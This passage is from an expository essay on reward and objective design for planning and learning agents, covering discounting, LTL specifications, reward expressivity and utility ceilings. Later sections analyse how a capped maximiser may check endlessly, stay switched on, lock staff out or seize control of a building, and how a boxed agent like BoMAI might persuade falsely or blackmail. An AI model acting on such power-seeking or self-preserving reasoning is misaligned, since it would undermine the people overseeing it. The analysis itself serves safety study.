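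It also sets a rate of exchange between speed and the probability of success. Suppose the only reward is 1 at the goal. One route succeeds with probability 0.6 and takes 2 steps, and another succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes 20. A reward on step t is multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹, so the routes are worth 0.6γ and 0.9γ¹⁹. They are equal when

γ¹⁸ = 0.6/0.9, or γ ≈ 0.978

At γ = 0.95, the quick route is worth 0.57 and the slow one 0.34. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.59 and 0.74. Only the agent with the lower discount factor accepts a 40% chance of failure to save 18 steps. At γ = 0.95, the slow route would have to be 2.5 times as likely to succeed as the quick one to match its value, which is impossible because the quick one already succeeds with probability 0.6.

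The old interpretation of γ as the probability of surviving another step explains the result. The value 0.9γ¹⁹ is the slow route's chance of success if the robot also has a 1 − γ chance of breaking down between steps. Maximizing this value makes sense for a robot that does break down at that rate, but it makes a reliable robot take unnecessary risks to finish sooner.

A designer who cares about lateness can instead set a deadline and maximise the probability of meeting it. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) describes this objective, with the deadline as a limit on path length, as preferable for someone averse to risk. The quick route is better with a limit of 10 steps, and the slow route is better with a limit of 30. The designer still has to choose a number, but a step limit is much easier to interpret than γ = 0.978.

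Teichteil-Königsbuch tested whether discounted costs could replace the two-stage rule. They could in two competition problems where no route was certain to reach the goal. Any γ above 0.95 gave the best policy in one problem, and any γ above 0.3 did in the other, but nobody could have known these thresholds in advance. In both problems, every failed run eventually incurred the same cost per step, so every kind of failure was equally bad.

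In a grid where failures had different costs, each door had a 0.25 probability of closing permanently, and a closed door added either 1 or 3 to the cost of every later move, depending on the route. Discounted planning did not find the policy with the highest chance of success, even with a discount factor γ above 0.99.

Raising γ further may not make the agent prefer the route that is more likely to succeed. Suppose one route fails 10% of the time and leaves the agent with a cost of 4 per step forever, while another fails 15% of the time and leaves it with a cost of 2 per step. As γ approaches 1, these endless costs outweigh all others, and the ratio of the two routes' expected costs approaches 0.1 × 4 to 0.15 × 2, or 4 to 3. The agent therefore prefers the route that fails more often. Freire and Delgado state a theorem that a γ close enough to 1 favours the policy with the higher chance of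 success, but this example shows that the theorem needs a further condition, such as equal costs per step in all dead ends. Their own experiments met that condition.

In a second version of the grid, crossing a door could make the goal disappear, and two routes had the same chance of success. Discounted planning achieved the highest probability of success this time, but its successful runs had a far higher cost than necessary. This happened because it chose the route with the lower cost after the goal had disappeared.

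### How much is a small gain in probability worth?

Freire and Delgado prove that putting the probability of success strictly first can require an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small increase in probability. In their example, a person wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can use a perfectly safe bridge 10,000 metres upstream, or walk a shorter distance and swim. Each attempt to swim forward succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries the swimmer one square downstream.

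Suppose the river takes ten successful strokes to cross, and the swimmer starts far enough upstream that only the twentieth slip is fatal. The chance of drowning is then about 1 in 63 million. Under the probability-first rule, the swimmer must still walk to the bridge, and would have to even if it were a thousand times further away. A capable agent following this rule would have reason to use unlimited resources to make its success slightly more certain.

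Freire and Delgado also compare a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The probability-first rule selects the higher-cost policy. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, a finite failure penalty D selects the same policy only when D exceeds 99,900, because 0.01 × D must exceed the cost difference of 999. Someone who would not accept a cost of 99,900 to turn certain failure into certain success should prefer the lower-cost policy.

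GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics) gives each run a score of u(C) + K if it reaches the goal and u(C) if it does not. C is the run's total cost, and u is a function that falls as cost rises but stays between two limits. If K is larger than the gap between those limits, any successful run scores higher than any failed run, whatever its cost. The agent can still accept a slightly higher risk of failure in exchange for a large reduction in cost.

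The limits on u also restrict how much risk the agent will accept. If the gap is 1, the agent can prefer a policy with a lower chance of success only if that chance, divided by the other policy's, exceeds K/(K + 1). With K = 1, it can reject a policy that is certain to succeed only for one that succeeds more than half the time. With any K above 89, it prefers the policy with probability 0.90 to the one with 0.89 regardless of their costs, because 0.89/0.90 = 89/90, which is less than K/(K + 1). The same K could still allow the swim, because the two chances of success there are almost identical. These guarantees hold in every problem, whereas a value of D that works in one problem may fail in another.

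*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) uses this kind of guarantee to compare criteria. Its example is a traveller at home at 11 in the morning who must be at the airport by 11 at night. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours with 0.998, and staying at home with 0. Under a probability-first rule, the traveller always leaves at once. GUBS can allow either departure time and rule out staying at home. According to the paper, the only other known criterion that lets a designer fix such a minimum ratio for all problems is a relaxed form of minimum cost given maximum probability.

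The guarantee makes planning harder, because the best action under GUBS can depend on how much cost the agent has already accumulated. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* counts this as a disadvantage. Freire and Delgado's experiments used the utility function u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which falls from 1 to 0.37 over the first 10 units of cost, but only from 0.007 to 0.002 between 50 and 60. An agent that has accumulated 50 units therefore loses almost no utility by taking a longer and safer route, even if it would have refused that route at the start. People usually call letting past costs affect a decision the sunk-cost fallacy, but here it follows from the stated objective.

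A more direct approach is to set the largest acceptable probability of failure and minimise cost within that limit. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) takes this approach because policies that minimise failure above all else can be too conservative. The best solution may involve choosing between policies at random. In the example with a certain route costing 3 and a coin flip costing 1, suppose the limit on failure is 10%. The agent can take the coin flip one time in five and the certain route otherwise. It then fails 10% of the time, and its average cost is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6, compared with 3 for always taking the certain route.

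Otsubo's method uses a discounted estimate of the failure probability, because the problem is difficult to solve with the exact probability. The estimate is never too low, so if a policy's estimate is within the limit, its true failure probability is too. But the estimate counts a slow success as a partial failure. A run that reaches the goal after 20 steps counts as 1 − γ²⁰ of a failure, or 0.18 at γ = 0.99, so γ has to be very close to 1 if the limit is strict and the task is long.

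All these criteria assume that the transition probabilities are correct. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how many unmodelled disturbances it takes to bring a policy's chance of success down to a required minimum. Its example is a drone that can fly close to some trees or keep its distance. Both paths reach the target if nothing unexpected happens, but a gust of wind could make the drone crash on the closer path, while the wider path leaves enough room to survive one.

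Grover and colleagues imagine an adversary that tries to make a given policy fail with as few disturbances as possible on average. The adversary's task is itself a stochastic shortest path problem, in which each disturbance adds 1 to the total being minimized.

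## Can "eventually" and "always" be written as rewards?

When we maximise the chance of reaching a goal, we treat the task as a statement that is true or false of each run, such as "the robot eventually reaches the depot". Suppose the delivery robot now works forever in a building that also has a stairwell and a charger. Its owner may want it to eventually reach the depot, never enter the stairwell, and keep returning to the charger.

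*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, is a formal language for such sentences. Engineers first used it to specify what computer systems should do over time. Its main operators are F, for "eventually", and G, for "always". The three sentences become F depot, G ¬stairwell (where ¬ means "not") and G F charger. The last one means that at every moment the robot will visit the charger again later, so it goes there infinitely often. The order of the operators matters: F G charger would mean the robot eventually goes to the charger and stays there for ever. An agent with an LTL objective maximises the probability that its run makes the sentence true.

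### From a sentence to a reward

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to derive rewards from a sentence such as "pick up the parcel, then reach the depot, and never enter the stairwell".

1. Translate the sentence into an *automaton*, a small set of stages with rules for moving between them. The stages here are "no parcel", "carrying", "delivered" and "failed". Entering the stairwell leads from any stage to "failed", which has no way out.
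2. Combine the automaton with the Markov decision process, so that each state is a pair of the robot's position and its stage. With 50 positions and four stages there are 200 states.
3. Attach rewards to the combined states, for example 1 for every step in "delivered" and 0 for every other step.
4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on the result.

The combined state supplies the memory the task needs. At the same spot in the building, the robot should head for the parcel if it isn't carrying one and for the depot if it is, and no rule based on position alone can do both. A program can track the combined state without knowing the transition probabilities, by updating the stage after each move it observes. An automaton with rewards attached is called a *reward machine*.

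With the average reward per step as the objective, these rewards make the expected average equal to the probability that the sentence comes true. A run that makes the sentence true spends all but finitely many steps in "delivered" and averages 1, while every other run averages 0. Alur and colleagues prove that such a translation exists for "eventually" and for "always", whatever the transition probabilities are. But, as with any average reward, the robot gains nothing by delivering sooner.

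### What discounting does to "eventually"

Discounting can make an agent prefer a quick route to a surer one, and when success is very rare on each try the effect is extreme. Suppose the robot can push at a jammed door as often as it likes, and each push opens the door with probability p = 0.000001. It will get through eventually with probability 1. If getting through gives a reward of 1, the discounted value of pushing is

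p + γ(1 − p)p + γ²(1 − p)²p + … = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

which is about 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. Suppose the robot could instead ram the door once, which opens it with probability 0.001 and otherwise jams it for good. Ramming is worth 0.001, ten times as much as pushing, so the discounted agent gives up a certain success for a 99.9% chance of failure.

For pushing to be worth even 0.5, γ must be about 0.999999. If each push worked one time in a billion, γ would need three more nines. Again, a designer who doesn't know the probabilities can't tell how close to 1 γ must be.

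Alur and colleagues prove that designing the rewards more carefully doesn't remove this problem. Their example has a small set of states and actions and a goal to reach. For any rewards and any discount factor γ below 1 that the designer fixes, there are transition probabilities under which some policy is optimal for the discounted reward but doesn't maximise the chance of reaching the goal. This holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history, so adding memory doesn't help.

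The proof uses a choice between two actions. In one version of the environment, action A always reaches the goal and action B leads to a place the agent can never leave, so the reward must favour A by some margin. In a second version, with slightly different probabilities, A occasionally fails, while after B the agent is certain to leave that place eventually and reach the goal. This takes so long that the discounted totals barely change, so the reward still favours A.

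### "Again and again"

Returning to the charger for ever is harder to express, because even average rewards can favour a policy that is less likely to do it. Suppose each step at the charger earns 1. A policy that visits it once every million steps makes the sentence true with certainty and averages 0.000001. A policy with a 90% chance of staying at the charger for ever and a 10% chance of falling down the stairwell averages 0.9. Alur and colleagues prove that, with average rewards, no single reward machine can work in every environment if its only input is whether the robot is at the charger. They leave open whether a designer could build a suitable machine for each set of states and actions.

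One method replaces the endless task with one that can end. Each time the robot visits the charger, the run ends in success with probability 1 − λ, where λ is slightly below 1, and the robot maximises its chance of ending in success. A robot that keeps returning to the charger will eventually succeed with probability 1.

But so may a robot that is going to fail. Suppose the short route to the charger passes the stairwell, and the robot falls with probability 0.002 between one visit and the next. It is sure to fall eventually, so its true chance of returning for ever is 0. A detour leaves the robot stuck 20% of the time before it has charged at all, and otherwise lets it charge safely for ever, so its true chance is 0.8. The short route wins the lottery with probability

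(1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − 0.002))

which is 0.83 at λ = 0.99, more than the detour's 0.8. At λ = 0.999 it is 0.33, and the detour is better. If the risk of a fall were 0.0001, though, the short route would score 0.91 at λ = 0.999 and come out ahead again. A large enough λ exists for every environment, but how large depends on the unknown probabilities. Alur and colleagues report the same limitation for a method that uses two discount factors.

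### Which sentences can an agent learn from finitely many trials?

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities also has to find out which action works. If the robot pushes the jammed door a thousand times, there is a 99.9% chance that every push fails, which is also what it would see if the door could never open. Under the discounted reward this hardly matters, because a robot that wrongly treats pushing as useless loses at most 0.0001, but under "eventually" the same mistake can lose the whole reward.

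In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) identified exactly which sentences have this problem. They use the standard of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. For any ε above 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, the learner must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of making the sentence true is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every environment, using a number of sampled moves at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

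They prove that an LTL sentence is learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning there is a number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the sentence is true.

| Sentence | Can a finite run prove it true? | Can a finite run prove it false? | Learnable with the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually reach the depot | Yes | No | No |
| Never enter the stairwell | No | Yes | No |
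| Return to the charger again and again | No | No | No |
| Reach the depot within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The impossibility proof rests on a pair of environments that look alike. In one, action a₁ reaches the goal with probability p per try and action a₂ reaches a dead end with probability p. In the other, the two actions swap roles. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Always choosing the right action succeeds with certainty, and always choosing the wrong one never succeeds. Until the learner has seen the agent leave the starting state, it can only guess which environment it is in. The chance of seeing no such move in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the learner needs

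N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.000001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.3 million samples, and if p is a thousand times smaller, it is about 2.3 billion. The learner doesn't know p, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues show that every sentence that isn't finitary has a pair of environments with this difficulty. They also ran existing algorithms on the example with values of p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

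Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such guarantee is possible for "always" sentences. In their version, a guarantee would limit how many of the policies a learner produces along the way fall short by more than ε. They showed that no such limit can depend only on the size of the problem, the sentence, and the required accuracy and confidence.

Suppose the robot can stay forever in one of two places, one safe and the other with a one-in-a-million chance per step of falling into the stairwell. The robot avoids the stairwell forever with probability 1 in the safe place and 0 in the other, yet a thousand steps in each would probably look identical. Alur and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of robustness. With discounted rewards, a small enough error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small loss. For "always", an arbitrarily small error can make the learner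 choose a policy that is certain to fail.

### Deadlines and known probabilities

Yang and colleagues list several ways to restore a guarantee. The simplest is to set a deadline, which makes the sentence finitary. For example, "never enter the stairwell" could become "do not enter it during a shift of 10,000 steps". The risky resting place then has a 1% chance of failure per shift, so a learner with a tolerance of ε = 0.01 may pick either place. The task is learnable because either choice is acceptable, but over 100 shifts in the risky place, the robot has a 63% chance of falling.

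A designer who knows something about the environment can sometimes keep the original sentence. If every possible move in the two-environment example has a probability of at least 0.001, about 2,300 samples from the starting state are enough for δ = 0.05. Alternatively, a designer can use an algorithm that runs for a set time and reports the smallest ε it can guarantee, though that ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

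### Learning in the limit

Recent work drops the guarantee after a finite number of samples and requires only that the learner converge to an optimal policy in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) credits Le and colleagues (2024) with the first method of this kind for every LTL sentence. Their method translates the sentence into average rewards, then solves a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1.

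Palasamudram and colleagues' own method for "eventually" doesn't use rewards. At stage k, it sets its guess for the smallest non-zero transition probability, the tolerance ε and the permitted chance of error δ all to 1/2ᵏ. It then collects enough samples to meet the PAC standard, provided the guess is no higher than the true value, and computes a policy from them. If the smallest probability is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 onwards. At some stage, ε also becomes smaller than the gap between the optimal policies and the next best, so any policy within ε of optimal is optimal. The values of δ add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages go wrong.

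After some stage, every policy the method produces is optimal. This is stronger than ordinary convergence, in which the policies' values may approach the best value without reaching it. But the stage depends on the smallest probability and on the gap between policies. The learner knows neither, so it can't tell when it has reached that stage, which is why the result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem.

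In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) reach the limit with a much simpler algorithm. It keeps one estimate for each state and action, fixed at 1 for goal states and 0 for dead ends. After each move, it shifts the estimate towards the best estimate in the next state, with no discount. With |S| states and |A| actions, it stores about |S| × |A| numbers, while methods that estimate every transition probability store up to |S|² × |A|. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is about 10,000 numbers compared with up to 10 million. On a standard set of benchmarks, one version of the algorithm found the optimal value every time with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

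The proof requires that the agent cannot stay forever among states where the run has not ended. The expected time until the run ends then takes the place of the discount factor in the usual proof. Without that condition, a wrong estimate can satisfy the undiscounted Bellman equation. For example, if a robot can wait in a sealed room, its true chance of reaching the depot is 0, but an estimate of 1 satisfies the equation because waiting leads back to a state with an estimate of 1.

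The corridor breaks the condition too, because the robot can wait. Chang and Bansal point to a standard repair, which merges every region where the agent can stay indefinitely into a single state. All the corridor's open positions would become one state with two ways out, the depot and the exit. Merging requires knowing which moves are possible, though not their exact probabilities, and a very rare move is easy to miss.

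### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Some tasks defeat rewards even when the designer knows every transition probability and the horizon is short. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three things a designer might mean by a "task":

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than the rest
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
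- a ranking of runs of a fixed length, which may also leave some pairs unranked

They consider finite environments, policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. For each of the three meanings of "task", they prove that some environment has a task that no such reward can express.

One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. A smaller case shows why it fails. Suppose the robot passes two junctions and may turn left or right at each, and the designer accepts left-left and right-right but neither mixture. If the turns don't affect which junction comes next, a policy's value is the reward from the first junction plus the discounted reward from the second. Therefore

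V(left-left) + V(right-right) = V(left-right) + V(right-left)

because each side contains the same four rewards. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both mixtures, the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward can express the task.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it calculates how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these figures by the unknown rewards and adding the results gives the policy's value, so requirements on values are linear equations or inequalities. The algorithm requires all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every other policy that differs from one of them in a single action to be worse by some margin. It then uses *linear programming*, a standard method for such problems, to find the rewards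 with the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards. At the junctions the largest margin is zero, so it reports that no suitable reward exists.

The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can be any real numbers. If the designer must choose them from a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward expresses it in both.

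In experiments with random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, nearly every setting produced some sets that could not be expressed as rewards. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were harder to express. I would not use these results to estimate how often real tasks are inexpressible, since nobody chooses a task by drawing policies at random.

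### Memory and several rewards

Memory solves the junction problem. If the state at the second junction includes the first turn, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a matching turn and 0 otherwise. The automaton provides the memory needed for the parcel task. Adding memory makes the set of states larger, so learning usually takes longer.

An agent's attitude to risk can also depend on the reward it has already collected. Suppose a designer wants to maximise the expected square root of the total reward, which makes the agent cautious when its total is low. The agent must choose between a sure 4 and a coin flip for 10 or nothing. With a total of 0 so far, the sure option is worth √4 = 2 and the coin flip √10/2, or about 1.58. With a total of 100, the sure option is worth √104 ≈ 10.20 and the coin flip (√110 + √100)/2 ≈ 10.24. As under GUBS, the best choice depends on the running total,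 so a Markov reward can express the objective only if the state includes that total. The designer can then reward each step with the increase in the square root of the total, and these increases add up to the square root of the final total.

Other tasks need more than one reward. Suppose the robot has one parcel, two hospital wards want it, and the designer wants to maximise the smaller of the two wards' chances of getting it. Tossing a fair coin gives each ward a chance of 0.5, while always choosing the same ward gives the other 0. Under any single reward, the coin toss's expected value is the average of the two deliveries' values, so it can never exceed the higher one. Memory doesn't help, because there is only one decision.

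The designer can instead keep a separate reward for each ward and maximise the smaller expected total. Otsubo's limit on the probability of failure likewise separates cost from failure, and its best policy may also be random. But an algorithm built to maximise one expected sum no longer applies directly, and someone has to decide how to trade off the separate totals.

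## Does a ceiling on reward make an agent stop?

Designers sometimes put a *ceiling*, or upper limit, on the reward or utility an agent can obtain, hoping that the agent will do enough and then stop. Whether it stops depends on which quantity they limit.

### What a designer can limit

The simplest ceiling limits the reward on each step but not how long the agent keeps collecting it. The racing agent that circled a target never got more than 1 on any step, and its best policy was still to circle forever.

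A ceiling on the whole episode's reward is stronger. Suppose the race gives no more reward once the undiscounted total reaches 10. Finishing earns 10 in 20 steps, and circling earns 10 in 40. The agent no longer has a reason to circle forever, but it has no reason to finish either, because both earn the same total.

A designer can also limit *utility*, a number U that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's goal. The agent then maximises E[min(U, c)], where E is the expected value and c is the ceiling. Utility can depend on facts that the agent never observes. A robot can add up the rewards it has received, but it can only estimate whether nine parcels are in the depot.

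The remaining option is to limit the expected value that the agent aims for. The agent accepts any plan with E[U] of at least c and doesn't look for a better one. For example, if U is the number of parcels delivered and c is 9, it accepts any plan that delivers at least nine parcels in expectation. Such an agent is called a *satisficer*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. Writers often use the word for capped maximisers too, but the two behave differently.

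| Plan | E[U] | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| 9 parcels for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| 1% chance of 2,000, otherwise none | 20 | 0.09 |

An agent with no ceiling gambles on the 2,000 parcels. A capped maximiser takes the certain 9. A satisficer accepts any of the three plans, because each has an expected value of at least 9. In the notation of the forum post *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer*, the capped maximiser maximises E[min(U, c)], while the satisficer maximises min(E[U], c).

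### Why a capped maximiser keeps working

The best-known argument against ceilings is that an agent can never be completely sure it has reached one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised it in *Superintelligence* (2014) with the example of a machine that must make a fixed number of paperclips and always has some reason to count them again.

Suppose a delivery robot's utility is 1 if a parcel is in the depot at the end of the day and 0 if it isn't. The robot has dropped the parcel off and is 99% confident that it is in the right place, so its expected utility is 0.99. It could go back and correct nine out of ten possible mistakes. That would raise its chance of success to 0.999, a gain of 0.009, so the robot checks whenever the downsides of checking would lower its expected utility by less than 0.009.

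Inspecting the depot helps only because the robot can then fix any problem it finds. If it could inspect the depot but not move the parcel, its confidence would go up in most cases and down in the rest, and the average would still be 0.99.

A second check of the same quality is worth 0.0009, a third 0.00009, and so on. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the robot checks once and stops. If the penalty is one millionth, it checks four times. If there is no penalty, it keeps checking until the day ends, because every check still adds something.

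The same reasoning applies to protecting the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody will remove the parcel by mistake, and the robot could then bring it back. Staying switched on is then worth 0.01 to the robot, and so is locking everyone out of the depot.

These gains are tiny, but an agent that cares about nothing else has no reason to pass them up. Multiplying every utility by a million wouldn't change any of its choices, so a gain of 0.01 is large or small only in comparison with what the agent's other options offer.

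The ceiling does make a large difference when the agent could lose what it already has. Suppose the robot could try to take control of the building. If it succeeds, its chance of keeping the parcel safe rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. If it fails, people take the parcel away and its utility is 0. The attempt raises expected utility only if its chance of success is above 0.99/0.9999, or about 99.01%. Without the ceiling, if control of the building let the robot deliver 1,000 parcels, each adding 1 to its utility, the attempt would raise expected utility at any chance of success above about 0.1%.

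So a ceiling on reward can deter an agent that might well fail, but it does little to deter one that is nearly certain to succeed, which is the case people worry about with very capable systems.

### When every action ties

Suppose instead that an agent is certain that its total reward is capped at 10, that it has already received 10, and that it cannot lose any of it. Every action then has the same value, so the agent neither gains nor loses by doing harm. If it drives a car, parking has the same value as driving into someone. Its behaviour depends on how its program breaks ties, which its designer may never have thought about.

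A satisficer can be indifferent between plans that fall short of the maximum expected utility. With a threshold of 0.9, it treats a harmless plan with expected utility 0.95 and a harmful one with 0.91 as equally acceptable, even though neither is certain to work.

Adding a second objective that applies only to ties, such as causing as little disturbance as possible, would do little to fix this, because a capped maximiser that is never quite certain of success will rarely face an exact tie. The probability-first rule has the same weakness, which is why the swimmer following it went to a distant bridge. The designer has to let the agent accept a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for less disturbance, and must therefore decide how much lower.

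### Costs and discounts

Penalizing effort is one way to make that trade. A penalty of 0.001 per check was enough to make the robot stop after one check. The effect depends on whether the designer subtracts the penalty before or after applying the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 9 and the robot has secured a utility of 12. If the objective is min(U − penalty, 9), the robot can incur a total penalty of up to 3 without lowering the objective, whereas if it is min(U, 9) − penalty, any penalty lowers it.

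The penalty also has to reflect what people care about. Locking the staff out of the building may use less electricity than walking back to check on a parcel, so a penalty on electricity use would favour the lockout. A penalty that is too high can also make the agent quit before finishing the job.

Discounting shrinks later gains but never makes them negative. At γ = 0.99, a check that adds 0.009 to the chance of receiving a reward of 1 in 100 steps is worth about 0.0033 now. A robot with no better option will still make the check. If checking reduces its immediate reward by 0.005, the robot will skip the check, although it would have made it without discounting.

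Even with a discount, a robot whose reward is capped at each step can still have a strong reason to stand guard. If it receives 1 for every step on which the parcel is in the depot, keeping the parcel there forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. Preventing a 1% risk of losing the parcel at the start is then worth 1, a hundred times as much as when only the end of the day counted.

### Ending the episode before power is useful

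*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes a different limit. Its agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises reward only within the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends if the operator leaves the room.

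BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator leaves. By then it has received all its reward for that episode. Money, allies or control of the building would come too late to increase that reward, even if BoMAI knew how to get them.

This assumes that BoMAI understands its situation. It learns by comparing models of the world, and a mistaken model might imply that events outside the room affect the current reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise models that need more memory. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model with this mistake needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model. Given that assumption, they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases.

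As preliminary evidence for the assumption, the paper reports that successful programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks used more memory in larger environments. It also proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over in some episodes to help it explore. BoMAI requires far more computation than any computer can perform, and the paper gives only informal arguments about how it behaves before it has learned enough.

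The episode's end limits where effort is useful, but not how hard the agent tries. BoMAI still has an incentive to make its answers convincing, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this failure by trial and error, for instance by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its previous answer. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent has no reason to avoid threatening damage outside, though they point out that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

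The operator also has to judge each answer before anyone has tried it outside. That may be acceptable for a mathematical proof, but it means the operator can't reward the agent for how well a business plan or a medical treatment worked.

### How much power would a modest aim call for?

More control would raise the robot's chance of keeping one parcel safe, but this alone doesn't show that real systems with modest aims would seize control. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often merge: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and, most strongly, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that well-known theorems don't establish the strongest claim, and that some of them are only about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown.

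He uses money as a comparison. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

The comparison bears on whether anyone will build a pure capped maximiser, but it doesn't help once one exists, because such an agent by definition has no other values to hold it back. Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who will use judgement when they choose an objective. He also cites a result by Dmitri Gallow that, with so few assumptions, most agents are likely to share only a handful of aims, including leaving less of the future to chance. The robot does this when it checks its parcel. Concluding that it would also take over the building requires further assumptions about costs and the chance of success, such as those in the 99.01% calculation.

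### Would a satisficer stay one?

A satisficer doesn't need the last 0.009, so it seems to avoid the problem of residual doubt, but Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that it may turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser of U achieves at least as high an expected U as a satisficer in the same position, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. So if a satisficer has found a plan that is good enough, becoming a maximiser and carrying on from there is good enough too. For an agent that can rewrite its own program, this may also be simpler than working out all the details of the plan first.

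Several commenters pointed out that this shows the change is acceptable to a satisficer, not that it is necessary. One commenter gave a case where it is necessary. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, but it can refuse them and get 10. A satisficer that always takes the first acceptable offer will take the 9, so before the toss its expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its threshold only by becoming a maximiser.

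The agent could avoid rewriting itself by choosing the complete policy "refuse the 9" before the toss. It would then act as a maximiser would, but only because the threshold equals the best achievable value. If the threshold were 8.5, both policies would be acceptable.

Another answer is to cap the utility function itself. An agent that maximises E[min(U, 9)] has a reason not to become an uncapped maximiser, because an uncapped maximiser would give up a certain 9 parcels for a 1% chance of 2,000. But the capped agent is already a maximiser, so it has all the reasons for checking and guarding described above. Armstrong and his critic eventually agreed on this, and concluded that they had mostly been arguing about the word "satisficer".

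Armstrong also considered requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold in future. He found that the agent could satisfy this by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because without new information its estimate would never fall.

The rule "accept any plan with E[U] of at least c" allows a satisficer to cause trouble without changing itself. Building a separate program that gathers resources without limit may be an easy way to reach the threshold, and that program might keep running after the satisficer has reached it.

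### Choosing from ordinary actions

The safety of a satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan it finds depends on the order in which it searches. *Quantilizers* make that order explicit with a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful human worker, would take each action. A quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

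This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With q = 0.01, an action that the worker would take once in a million decisions has a probability of at most one in 10,000. The expected harm from a decision is also at most 100 times the worker's, for any measure of harm that is never negative, so the designer doesn't have to list the possible harms in advance. According to the discussion in *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer*, this is the main attraction, because an agent should know where its measure of success is reliable, and the base distribution marks out that region.

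The guarantee weakens as decisions accumulate. Over 10,000 decisions, a one-in-10,000 limit allows one such action on average. The method also depends on the worker being safe and sometimes doing the job well. If the worker almost never finds a good solution, the quantilizer will rarely find one unless q is very small, and a small q weakens the guarantee.

### Aiming for a target exactly

An *aspiration-based* agent aims to make its expected total equal a target. If the target for the parcel is a 0.99 chance of success, the robot has no reason to raise the chance to 0.999, because that would overshoot. This removes the incentive to keep checking, which neither a ceiling nor a small penalty for effort can remove completely.

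The difficulty is to pass the target from one step to the next so that the whole run averages out correctly. Let V_min(s) and V_max(s) be the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy can achieve from state s. The agent can calculate V_max with the Bellman equation, and V_min with the same equation using "min" in place of "max". Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a) are the corresponding limits once the agent has taken action a. An undiscounted target A is achievable after that action only if it lies between them. Its relative position is

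λ = (A − Q_min(s, a)) / (Q_max(s, a) − Q_min(s, a))

and the agent gives the next state s′ a target at the same relative position:

A′ = V_min(s′) + λ · (V_max(s′) − V_min(s′))

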